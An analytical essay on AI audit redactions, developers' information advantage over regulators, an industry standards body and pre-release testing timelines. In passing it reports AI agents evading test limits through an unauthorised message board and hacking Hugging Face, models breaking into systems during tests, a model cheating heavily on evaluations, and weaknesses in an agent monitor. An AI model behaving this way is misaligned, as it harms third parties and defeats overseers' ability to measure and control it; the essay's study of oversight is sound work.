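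The terms of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* favoured the companies more than readers could easily see. Any company could withdraw partway through and remove or anonymise any non-public information about itself. METR mentioned removals only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so some supporting details were left out without a note. Participants received a draft a week before publication, but METR did not ask for their approval.

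METR's new approach, published on October 14, lets it tell readers whether a company used its right to redact and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material. This helps with the problem in Dye's model, in which outsiders cannot distinguish a company that is hiding bad news from one that has no news. Under the earlier terms, a report with several small redactions could look the same as a complete one.

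### The November report on Anthropic

The first big test of these terms was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much Anthropic's models were speeding up the company's research. If models help build better models, dangerous abilities could appear inside a company before anyone outside notices.

*METR의 Anthropic 내부 AI R&D 가속 평가* (Park, 2026), a detailed Korean summary, describes how the project worked. Four lead authors and their colleagues, equivalent to two and a half full-time staff, worked on it for 11 weeks, from August 12 to October 29. The project was separate from the six-person embedded team. The researchers could not browse Anthropic's systems and had to request each item. Anthropic refused a few requests as too sensitive. The researchers worked on Anthropic's computers and took no payment, but could use its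 models for free to analyse data.

Anthropic gave METR measurements from different stages of training, the computing power used for each, test scores for unreleased models, its own analyses of the speedup, and forecasts for a future model. METR also held about 15 interviews with staff. It neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026).

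Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. Anthropic's models gained 15 points a year on this index before October 2025 and 29 points a year afterwards, 1.9 times as fast. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that other ways of analysing the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speedup.

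METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages on October 22. The public version appeared on November 5, without most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could not publish:

- key intermediate measures of progress;
- estimates of algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in method that get more from the same computing power;
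- details of the bottlenecks that might slow research down;
- details of Anthropic's forecasts.

METR's report includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR said that this table, or notes elsewhere in the report, covered every removal that mattered to its conclusions. But some removals were hard to describe without revealing the confidential information.

The published evidence was not always the best. It included informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji and said, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, but readers cannot see the training measurements it found more useful. METR also said that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have drawn a different conclusion from it.

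### Five redactions in March

Eight months earlier, redactions had mattered much less. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's case that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to help cause a catastrophe through misaligned actions. Anthropic gave METR the full report, including five passages removed from the public version. For each one, METR considered its content, whether Anthropic had given the right reason for removing it, whether the removal struck a fair balance with the public interest, and whether the removal affected any of METR's disagreements with the report.

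Anthropic labelled four of the five redactions as protecting intellectual property. METR thought the labels were appropriate, although one of the four passages was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. Anthropic labelled the fifth redaction as protecting public safety, and METR would have added "operational security" because the passage also concerned the company's own defences.

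METR concluded that publishing any of the five redacted passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk, though it thought Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little downside. The redacted material had little influence on METR's conclusions.

Anthropic also let METR publish some unflattering facts it had shared privately. Anthropic's tests of whether the model could carry out a suspicious side task unnoticed had methodological problems. An automated scan for training tasks that might encourage power-seeking had failed on 4% of them, though staff then did a basic check of those by hand. These facts would be of almost no use to a rival, but a company mainly concerned with its image would have wanted to remove them.

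METR published a harsher verdict in May, after reviewing Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research: "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion" (METR, 2026). One problem was that Anthropic had relied on a survey of how staff used the model, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

Anthropic may have removed so much more in November because the subjects were different. The March report relied heavily on tests of a model's behaviour, which Anthropic could describe without explaining how it trains models. Measuring the speed of research requires the company's records of what improves training. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic wrote the March report itself and could leave out secrets from the start, and METR did not review whether Anthropic should have included more of what it shared privately. By November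 Anthropic had also published its share prospectus, which gave it another reason to be careful.

### The Hugging Face investigation

OpenAI limited its outside investigators in a different way. In July several of its agents got around the limits of a test by communicating through an unauthorised message board, then hacked Hugging Face, according to the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). The three researchers who later investigated had only six days and seven agreed questions, and OpenAI could redact their report. METR's website lists the result as a "brief independent investigation".

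Agreeing on the questions in advance can protect a company's reputation without any redactions, because the report never covers subjects outside those questions. Counting redactions would miss this form of control. Six days also leave little time to follow up on unexpected findings. A narrow investigation can still be reasonable, particularly after an attack, when the public wants quick answers and the company's engineers are busy.

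Anthropic narrowed the November study too. METR's contract included a check of how Anthropic divided its computing power between improving its models' capabilities and making them safe. Anthropic dropped this check midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion, and METR was able to tell readers that this had happened.

Secrecy is a weak explanation for dropping the check. Park notes that Anthropic had published its own figure for the share of computing power spent on safety research in September, and METR could already see how much training compute each area used. A proper check might have revealed individual research projects or taken too much staff time. It might also have shown that the published figure was too high.

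### What the removals suggest about motive

The clearest sign of concern about reputation came before METR's study was finished. Anthropic's public risk report in August described a significant speedup from AI that had "not yet" reached a factor of 2. Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite, with a best estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could still plausibly be above 2.

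The number matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling as an early warning. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the warning threshold. A rival would have learned almost nothing from Anthropic's private doubt, so leaving it out did little to protect a secret.

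However, Anthropic let METR publish the doubt in November, though it had the right to redact any non-public information. The table shows how different kinds of evidence fit the two motives. Its judgements about usefulness and embarrassment are rough because the public cannot read the missing material.

| Evidence about Anthropic | Did METR publish it? | Useful to a rival? | Embarrassing? |
|---|---|---|---|
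| Algorithmic progress estimates | No | Yes | Probably not |
| Details of bottlenecks | No | Yes | Possibly, if little stood in the way of faster progress |
| Details of forecasts | No | Yes | Possibly, if they were alarming |
| Key intermediate measures | No | Probably | Unclear |
| Index scores of unreleased models | Yes | A little | Probably not |
| Flaws in its own safety tests | Yes, in March | Hardly | Yes |
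| Private doubt about the factor of 2 | Yes, in November | Hardly | Yes |
| Division of computing power | No, as Anthropic dropped the check | A little | Possibly |

Anthropic mostly let METR publish embarrassing conclusions but removed technical details, as we would expect from a company protecting its methods. Embarrassment also doesn't explain the November redactions well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR to be implying that the hidden evidence made an even stronger case for a speedup, and fast progress may impress investors even if it worries regulators.

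This is still only moderate evidence. If METR's terms guaranteed that it could publish its main conclusions, their publication shows that Anthropic was willing to sign such terms, but not that it later chose not to interfere. Allowing criticism can also improve a company's reputation, especially if its competitors allow less. The pattern comes from one company and one evaluator, although OpenAI has also let METR publish criticism. METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents, according to Bot Mutiny, and OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected systems in use.

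An evaluator could give readers better evidence of whether a company edited a report selectively, without revealing any secrets. Suppose METR had 20 important pieces of evidence, 10 suggesting high risk and 10 suggesting low risk, and the company removed 12. If METR could report that six of the 12 were alarming and six were reassuring, readers would have little reason to suspect selective editing, but they would have good reason if ten were alarming and only two were reassuring. This resembles Turner's comparison of published and unpublished antidepressant trials, although some evidence is too ambiguous to sort this way.

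### When evidence of risk is also a secret

The companies' best argument for redactions is that the same fact can be useful to both an evaluator and a rival. For example, a new training method might achieve the same test score with a quarter of the computing power. An evaluator needs this number to separate progress due to better methods from progress due to more spending on chips. A rival would learn that such an improvement is possible and, if the report named the stage of training, where to look for it. An evaluator could also use a list of bottlenecks to judge what might slow the company down, while a rival could use it to decide which problems to solve first.

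A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that such overlaps lead to arguments and redactions, though Reuters quotes no example this specific. The overlap also limits what a developer can safely promise. Amodei promised evaluators control over "key findings", and METR published its key findings in November, but it could not publish the evidence readers would need to check them.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is partly about safety. If a race between AI companies is dangerous, helping competitors move faster could increase the danger. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, said the details could show other labs how to go faster, but accepted that removing them made METR's work harder to check. The argument has some force, but it would justify hiding almost anything a leading company does well, and it also serves that company's interest in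 keeping its lead.

Evaluators object that redactions leave readers with little to judge by except the evaluator's reputation. METR said the public had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". That reliance makes small conflicts of interest matter more. One member of the METR team had discussed a job at Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. Readers could worry less about such ties if they could check the evidence themselves.

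Criticising redactions is also risky for an evaluator. Bot Mutiny reports METR's acknowledgement that its willingness to do so could affect its future access to companies. METR has no legal right of access to Anthropic, so it must weigh including more in this report against its chance of writing another. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get the report at all, and suggested that Congress should subpoena the full version.

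Drug companies in Europe have to justify their proposed redactions to the European Medicines Agency, which rejects most of them. Anthropic, by contrast, could remove non-public information from METR's report without having to justify the removals to anyone. An independent referee could read the full text and settle disputes about individual passages, but the referee would also have to keep the information confidential.

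### Why a proof cannot choose the words

Cryptography could make a redacted report easier to check. Before showing the report to the company, an evaluator could add random characters to each paragraph and publish a fingerprint of the result. The random characters would prevent anyone from guessing a short passage from its fingerprint. Readers could later confirm that the visible paragraphs had not changed and count the missing ones. A zero-knowledge proof could show that a number, such as an estimate of algorithmic progress, was above an agreed threshold without revealing the number.

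But a proof that the figure was 1.97 could not have settled how to describe it. "Less than two" is true and "roughly two" is fair, but the first suggests that the company has not yet reached the warning threshold, while the second suggests that it may have. METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more. The contract determines who chooses between the two descriptions.

The same problem arises when the developer and the evaluator decide which numbers to prove, because a developer that holds the data can refuse to prove an awkward one. Some findings also don't come from calculations. METR interviewed researchers about what might limit further progress and weighed their answers against the company's records. A proof could show that nobody had altered those records, but not that METR had interpreted them well.

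A better contract could help with all of these problems. It could let the company correct factual errors and publish a reply, but give the evaluator the final say on wording. It could also require a reason for each redaction, as in METR's March review, and require both sides to disclose any question they dropped.

### Parliament's request for the full report

The British House of Commons business committee has since asked Anthropic for the redacted evidence, in a letter from its chair, Liam Byrne, on November 27. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused on December 4. White (2026) explained the refusal in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, saying that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but that the missing information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White called the loss of outside verification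 "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess".

Byrne answered the same day in a letter also titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026). Byrne accepted that there was a case for not publishing sensitive material and asked for a confidential copy by December 11, but added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

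The new request is for the same content under greater secrecy, so Anthropic's answer will be some evidence of its motive. If it agrees, its stated fear of helping rivals becomes more credible. A refusal would be harder to interpret, because Anthropic might doubt that a committee of politicians could keep a 100-page document secret. Anthropic could remove much of that doubt by letting the members read the report at its London office, without phones or copies. If it refused that too, fear of leaks would be a much weaker explanation.

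## Information advantage as bargaining power over regulators

The MPs who asked Anthropic for METR's redacted evidence knew that it existed because METR had listed most of what was missing. Regulators often have no such list. They depend on a developer to tell them what its models can do, how to measure those capabilities and what a new rule would cost. The developer can shape the rules through its answers without lying or protecting a trade secret. An outside audit weakens this influence, so a developer might refuse one even if it were certain that nothing would leak.

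### How knowing more becomes influence

In a hypothetical case, a developer finds that its unreleased model enables 25% of novices to complete a dangerous laboratory task. Legislators who have not seen this result ask what share the law should set as the limit. The developer suggests 30%, which is a round number and just above its model's result. The developer has said nothing false, but legislators who knew the result would at least ask why the limit should be 30% and not 20%.

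Something similar may have happened in Europe. A think tank researcher interviewed for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) said that companies had tried to raise the computing threshold in the EU AI Act so that fewer models would count as advanced.

A developer may also have the only tests of its models. A former congressional staffer told Wei's team that companies like to argue "in the technical weeds", and compared this to debating strategy with the military using the military's own statistics. METR knew what better evidence would look like, so it could object when Anthropic relied on a staff survey to judge the risks of automated research. An official without that knowledge might have accepted the survey.

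Developers also decide when officials learn about a new capability. After Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos in April 2026, the White House considered reviewing the most capable models before release. That does not show that Anthropic timed its announcement for political effect, but a company could reveal an alarming result just before a vote to encourage stricter rules, or wait until just after to avoid them.

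Companies' warnings about the harm regulation would do are also hard to check. When OpenAI said in 2024 that SB 1047 would slow innovation, only OpenAI had the release schedules and staffing plans needed to estimate the effect on its own work. Wei's interviewees said that companies regularly tell policymakers that regulation could make the United States lose its race with China, a claim that is even harder to verify.

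Finally, a company can write the standard others will judge it by. Legislators need a starting point, and a published company policy provides one. The same former staffer thought large companies might want the law to copy what they already do, since they would have little to change while their competitors would have to catch up.

### Too much information or too little

The legal scholar Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, explained how companies can gain control of a regulation by supplying too much information. Wagner's main examples are American pollution rules, and the process works roughly like this:

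1. An agency proposes a rule, and anyone may send it comments of any length.
2. The law requires the agency to consider all of them, and a company can threaten to sue if it doesn't. Companies therefore have good reason to send too much.
3. Environmental and consumer groups cannot afford to read and answer everything, so they drop out.
4. The agency is left facing one well-funded side, and some of that side's preferences end up in the final rule.

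Wagner calls this information capture. Older theories of regulatory capture mostly describe companies winning over officials with political support or the promise of a job. Information capture can happen when officials are honest and determined to resist, and even when companies are not trying to manipulate anyone. Wagner blames the lack of a filter, since agencies cannot limit the length of comments the way appeal courts limit the length of briefs.

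AI companies seem to gain more from withholding information from regulators than from sending them too much. Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. The experts included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and think tank staff from the US, the EU and the UK. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviewer showed them a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

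| Way of influencing policy | What it involves | Interviews naming it, of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Deciding which problems, measures and solutions people discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding or steering university research | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts or releasing only flattering ones | 9 |
| Status | Using technical or social prestige | 7 |
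| Media capture | Influencing news coverage | 7 |
| Information overload | Sending more than officials can assess | 1 |

Their examples of withholding included OpenAI publishing less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. Wagner's kind of capture came up only once, which makes sense because there were few detailed AI rules to comment on in early 2024. It could become more common as agencies write more of these rules.

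The counts reflect which methods these experts noticed and don't measure how much each method changed policy. The sample was small and not random, and the table may have prompted some answers. Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI, and Wei and colleagues warn against claiming that they have. Birhane, Angius and colleagues are less cautious in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, where they accuse governments of complicity.

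*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested part of Wagner's theory by counting the sources cited in 2,664 public comments on 40 American proposals and requests for information about AI. Businesses cited less evidence than other commenters in comments of the same length, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. The team found little support for the idea that public comments alone allow information capture.

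This is useful evidence against the simple claim that companies overwhelm AI regulators with research. But a comment can be long and technical without citing anything, and the analysis left out reports attached to comments. The records also don't cover private meetings.

### An industry standards body

The clearest recent case of companies proposing their own standards began in July 2026, when Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an American organisation to test the most powerful models before release. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US brokers. Brokers fund FINRA, but the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises it and must approve most of its rules. Hassabis wrote that funding for the AI body would "likely mostly come from industry" because it would need expensive staff and computing power,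 according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google began meeting in July to discuss forming a standards body. They disagreed about the government's role, according to *AI三巨头7月起密谈组建标准机构，阿莫代伊“控速论“实为机构化进程铺路？* (2026), a report from the Chinese financial news site 金融界. Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the labs would have to create the body without US government support. Amodei's plan included the government, and Hassabis wanted industry funding with federal supervision.

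By late September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had decided to go ahead with a standards body without government oversight, and hoped to start by early 2027. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the body would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents. It would also certify outside auditors, so an organisation created by developers would decide who is qualified to examine them. Nobody had said what the body could do to a company that broke the rules.

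Critics argued that the companies were setting their own terms. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety and said the real dispute was over who writes the rules. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta advised President Trump against the idea. The White House adviser David Sacks had repeatedly called the wider push for regulation "regulatory capture". *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) notes his argument that a slowdown arranged by the leading labs could preserve their lead.

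Cohere and Meta compete with the three companies, so they have their own interests here. Wei and colleagues had already questioned the sincerity of companies that accuse others of capture when the accusation helps them. Most of Wei's interviewees feared weak rules or none, which is nearly the opposite of Sacks's worry. Only three discussed companies using rules against competitors, and one thought such barriers irrelevant when training a model costs billions of dollars. Such barriers may matter more now that many businesses use cheap open-weight models, which strict rules could push off the market.

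The plan is weak evidence that the companies wanted to escape supervision. Stan reports that they first wanted federal oversight and changed course after a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. But the plan could still give them much the same influence as if escaping supervision had been their aim, because the people who know most about the models would write the tests and no supervisor could overrule them.

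A government regulator might not be neutral either. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against a central AI regulator partly because companies could capture it, perhaps without any corruption. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026), Gadinis prefers independent standard-setters and auditors to a regulator under White House control. But independence is hard to arrange. Olson points out that many AI safety organisations employ former lab staff and accept free access to the labs' models.

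### Expertise or leverage?

Regulators need to hear from developers. A contributor to Semafor's *Debatable* argued that excluding the people who build AI "sets the table for ignorant policy". But developers' testimony can persuade as well as inform. Wei's former staffer recalled a hearing at which experts from a cryptocurrency exchange mixed "genuinely helpful information" with points that suited their employer.

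A company that wants only to help regulators, not to gain leverage over them, should show officials the data behind its advice, support their efforts to build their own tests, and say the same things in private as in public. Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private, which looks more like an attempt to gain leverage. But a company could also have honest doubts about the details of a bill whose aim it supports.

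Developers have sometimes given up their information advantage voluntarily. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests, and it let METR publish flaws in its safety evaluations. Officials might otherwise not have learned about either for a long time. OpenAI has backed the FRONTIER Act, which *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes as requiring labs to embed outside evaluators. A company trying to keep its information advantage would have reason to oppose that requirement, although the bill also offers OpenAI relief from state laws.

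Alarming disclosures can also increase a company's influence, because officials seek advice from the people who found the danger. A better test is whether a company reveals facts that weaken its own case. Anthropic's record is mixed. It left its private doubt about the speed of its research out of its public risk report, but later let METR publish it.

There is good reason to think that developers' knowledge gives them influence, but much less evidence that any developer has refused an audit to keep that influence.

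### One answer and no next question

Privacy technology could leave most of this advantage in place. Suppose a regulator and a developer agree to test a model on 500 questions about dangerous biology inside a secure enclave, and to treat a score above 50% as a warning. The enclave reports 31%, so the model passes.

An inspector who could read the answers might notice that the model got 155 questions right, got 145 wrong and refused to answer the other 200. It got 52% of the 300 questions it answered right. The obvious next step would be to test a version of the model that doesn't refuse. A regulator who sees only the overall score of 31% has no reason to ask for that test, while the developer, which can study its own model however it likes, may already know the result.

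The enclave could also report the number of refusals. This would raise the maximum leak from about 9 bits to about 17, still a negligible part of a large model. A developer that released the score but not the number of refusals could hardly claim that it withheld the number to protect its weights.

Regulators could reserve the right to ask a certain number of follow-up questions, or to read a random sample of the answers. Both would help, but regulators would still have to know roughly what they were looking for, and people often find the most important problem while looking for something else.

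This complicates the earlier test of a developer's motives. A narrow, private audit exposes fewer secrets than an open inspection and leaves the developer with more bargaining power. A company that refuses the inspection but accepts the audit may be worried about leaks, or it may want to keep the regulator from learning too much. The regulator could learn more about the company's motive by proposing an audit with the same security but broader questions.

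### Reducing the advantage

The most direct remedy is a legal right to inspect, like the one the FRONTIER Act would give its licensed reviewers, because inspectors can follow up on whatever they find. Access alone is not enough, as examiners at Silicon Valley Bank learned. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers also need measurement standards, a way to report failures and a rule requiring companies to fix them.

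Compulsory reporting would reduce a developer's control over when it discloses information. A law could require companies to report the results of agreed tests, however unfavorable, every three months and within days of any serious incident. Wei and colleagues think reporting and monitoring could limit both agenda-setting and selective disclosure. Wagner's work suggests limiting how much companies send. A short standard form, with the raw data available on request, would be more useful than thousands of pages that nobody has time to read.

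Staff exchanges can teach officials things that no form would cover, such as which internal tests researchers trust. But officials who hope to be hired by a developer may go easy on it, and staff on loan may bring their employer's assumptions with them. Wei's former congressional staffer said that extra technical expertise sometimes made the most extreme regulation less likely. The experts may have prevented bad rules, or they may have protected the industry. Governments could reduce these risks by paying exchange staff themselves and limiting which jobs they can take afterwards, though strict limits would discourage some of the people governments most need. Government testers can gain similar knowledge by working on many companies' models. The UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) draws on three years of such work, but the institute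 says it is not trying to impose requirements on developers.

Wagner also suggests setting powerful companies against each other, since a competitor has the resources to read the technical details and a reason to find mistakes. Elon Musk made a similar proposal in September 2026, calling for the leading American and Chinese companies to test each other's models before release. Rivals would know what to ask, but they are also the companies a developer most wants to keep its methods from. Secure enclaves could be especially useful here, because they would let a rival run its own tests without seeing the weights.

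## Release deadlines and the time an audit takes

Any test before release takes time, and a developer earns nothing from a finished model until it is released. A developer can therefore have a commercial reason to refuse an audit even if it expects no leaks and no bad findings.

### From finished model to release

Outside testing usually falls in the last few weeks before a release and goes roughly like this:

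1. **Access.** The developer gives evaluators a checkpoint, which is a saved version of the model. For GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) received the final model, its raw chain of thought and a setup guide.
2. **Test runs.** The evaluators run their standard tests.
3. **Probing for hidden capability.** A model may score badly because it had poor instructions or tools, or because it held back. Evaluators read what it did, change the setup and try again.
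4. **Reply.** The developer checks the draft report for errors and secrets, and decides whether to fix anything.
5. **Publication.** The developer releases the model and the evaluator publishes its findings.

METR received GPT-5 on July 10, 2025, and shared preliminary results on August 1. OpenAI released the model on August 7, so it had six days to act on the results. A serious problem found that late would probably have meant postponing the launch.

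The third step is the hardest to schedule. METR estimates the length of software task at which a model fails half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that its estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither estimate robust. More time might not have helped, because the cheating was the main problem.

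Responding to an audit can also take time. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models, outside reviewers spent several weeks examining how it had tested them for dangerous uses. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the reviewers' comments led the company to change the tests.

### How many days evaluators get

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists the testing periods that companies and evaluators have disclosed. Miclchen used Claude Opus 4.6 for the research and checked some of its answers. The table gives the main periods from 2025 and 2026. Its last row comes from Ticong (2026), *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

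| Model | Release | Evaluator | Time before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier checkpoint |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week for most of the work |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | About 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 4 weeks of access, 3 of testing |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week |
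| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | 1 week |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | 8 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | By September 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | None |

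The EU's code of practice considers at least 20 business days, or four weeks, appropriate for evaluating most serious risks. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, gives the same figure for substantially new systems. Only GPT-5's evaluation reached 20 days, and only if we count the time evaluators had access rather than the time they spent testing. The UK institute had three days with Opus 4.6, or 15% of the recommended time.

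Apollo Research received its first checkpoint of Opus 4.6 twelve days before launch. It expected the necessary experiments to take a significant amount of time and declined to give a formal assessment.

The shortfall may be smaller than it looks. Many companies don't disclose testing periods, and an evaluator who tested Opus 4.5 in November could reuse much of that work on Opus 4.6 in February. But the figures can also overstate the time evaluators had, since an evaluator who gets access a week before launch may not have the whole week to test.

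Ticong points out that an evaluator who misses the window can still find problems later, but too late for the developer to change the safeguards before launch. Ticong reports no reason for Anthropic's refusal over Mythos 5.1, so the refusal may have had nothing to do with time.

### The shorter tests of 2025

*OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (Chivers, 2025) cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. Testers had six months for GPT-4 but only days for o3. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* adds that OpenAI reportedly wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI.

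Windows Central reports that one person familiar with the GPT-4 tests said the tests revealed dangerous capabilities two months in. None of the testing periods in the table is that long. But evaluators now have ready-made tests and may find the same problems sooner.

METR had about three weeks with o3 and o4-mini, so "days" did not apply to every tester. When asked about the story, OpenAI pointed to its newly revised safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. Four months later METR got four weeks with GPT-5, but no later test in the table lasted more than two weeks.

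### What a four-week delay costs

Suppose a developer has revenue of $50 billion a year and a new model that would add 10%, or $5 billion a year. A four-week delay then costs

$5 billion × 4/52 ≈ $385 million

or nearly $14 million a day. Brundage and colleagues estimate that their lightest audit costs at most $600,000, so the wait would cost more than 600 times as much as the auditor.

The loss could be much smaller than $385 million. That figure is revenue, and the company would save the cost of running the model for those weeks. Some customers would buy later, and if the model then stayed on sale four weeks longer, the company would lose little. An audit also delays release only by the time it adds to the developer's own testing. If the developer needs three weeks for final tests and outsiders work at the same time, a four-week audit adds one week, or about $96 million in revenue.

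The cost of the delay could also be larger, because customers may not wait. If the delay drove away customers who bring in 1% of the company's revenue, losing them for a year would cost another $500 million. Cryptographic proofs could lengthen the wait, since producing them takes many times as much computing as the test itself.

The calculation also leaves out the losses an audit might prevent. If a disastrous release would cost the company $10 billion, a four-week audit would need to reduce the chance of such a release by about 4 percentage points to cover the cost of the delay.

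Developers do sometimes accept a delay. OpenAI postponed GPT-6 Astra earlier in 2026 because of what the model could do in a cyberattack, according to The Next Web (2026). But OpenAI was responding to a known danger, while an audit also delays models that turn out to be safe.

### An argument about days

The best evidence that companies object to delay itself comes from the White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order set up a voluntary arrangement in which a developer can give the government access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. It also promises protection for confidentiality and intellectual property.

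A draft from May had allowed 90 days for review. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that some industry officials wanted 14 days. Many companies preferred a shorter review because models develop quickly, according to CNN's *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models* (2026).

BGR found only two notable differences between the draft and the final order: the number of days and a role for the secretary of commerce. Neither concerns secrecy. A shorter access period does leave less time for theft, but the industry reportedly wanted it for speed. This is close to the test of a refusal described earlier, which keeps the protection against leaks the same and changes another term. It suggests that delay is a separate obstacle from confidentiality, though the companies were negotiating how long to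 grant access, not refusing it.

In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), the law firm Skadden advised developers to consider whether to build the 30 days into their release schedules, even though the 30 days were voluntary.

### Why a developer won't wait alone

Waiting for an audit costs a developer more when its competitors don't wait too. Suppose two developers have new models ready to release. If both wait for an audit, each loses $100 million in sales but gains $150 million because customers trust AI more. If only one waits, it loses $400 million and its rival gains $200 million.

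| | Elm waits | Elm releases at once |
|---|---|---|
| **Cedar waits** | Each gains $50 million | Cedar loses $400 million, Elm gains $200 million |
| **Cedar releases at once** | Cedar gains $200 million, Elm loses $400 million | No change for either |

Cedar earns more by releasing at once whatever Elm does, and the same is true for Elm. Both therefore release at once and gain nothing, when each could have gained $50 million if both had waited. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A developer in this position could refuse an audit for itself and still sincerely support a law that required the same audit for everyone.

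Some companies apply similar reasoning in their safety policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

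A comparable footnote in Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed weaker safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the risk. Under Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework, the company's adoption of the protocols might also depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

These clauses concern safeguards, not testing periods, and a company that uses one has to meet some conditions. But they show that developers are willing to say publicly that their precautions depend partly on their rivals. A week of outside testing is easier to cut than a safeguard, because customers won't notice it's missing.

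### A common testing period

The obvious remedy is to make every developer wait equally long. If Cedar finishes a model on March 1 and Elm on March 15, a four-week test moves their releases to March 29 and April 12, so Cedar keeps its two-week lead. Competition law may prevent companies from arranging such a delay privately, so a government would probably have to set the period. Foreign developers not covered by the rule would still gain ground, which is a serious weakness if they are close behind.

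The June order does this only in part. Its 30-day period is about as long as the EU's 20 business days, but it is a maximum, so a developer could offer two days and still take part. The government finalised the details in August but had not published them by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Without published terms, a developer cannot easily tell whether its rivals are waiting as long as it is.

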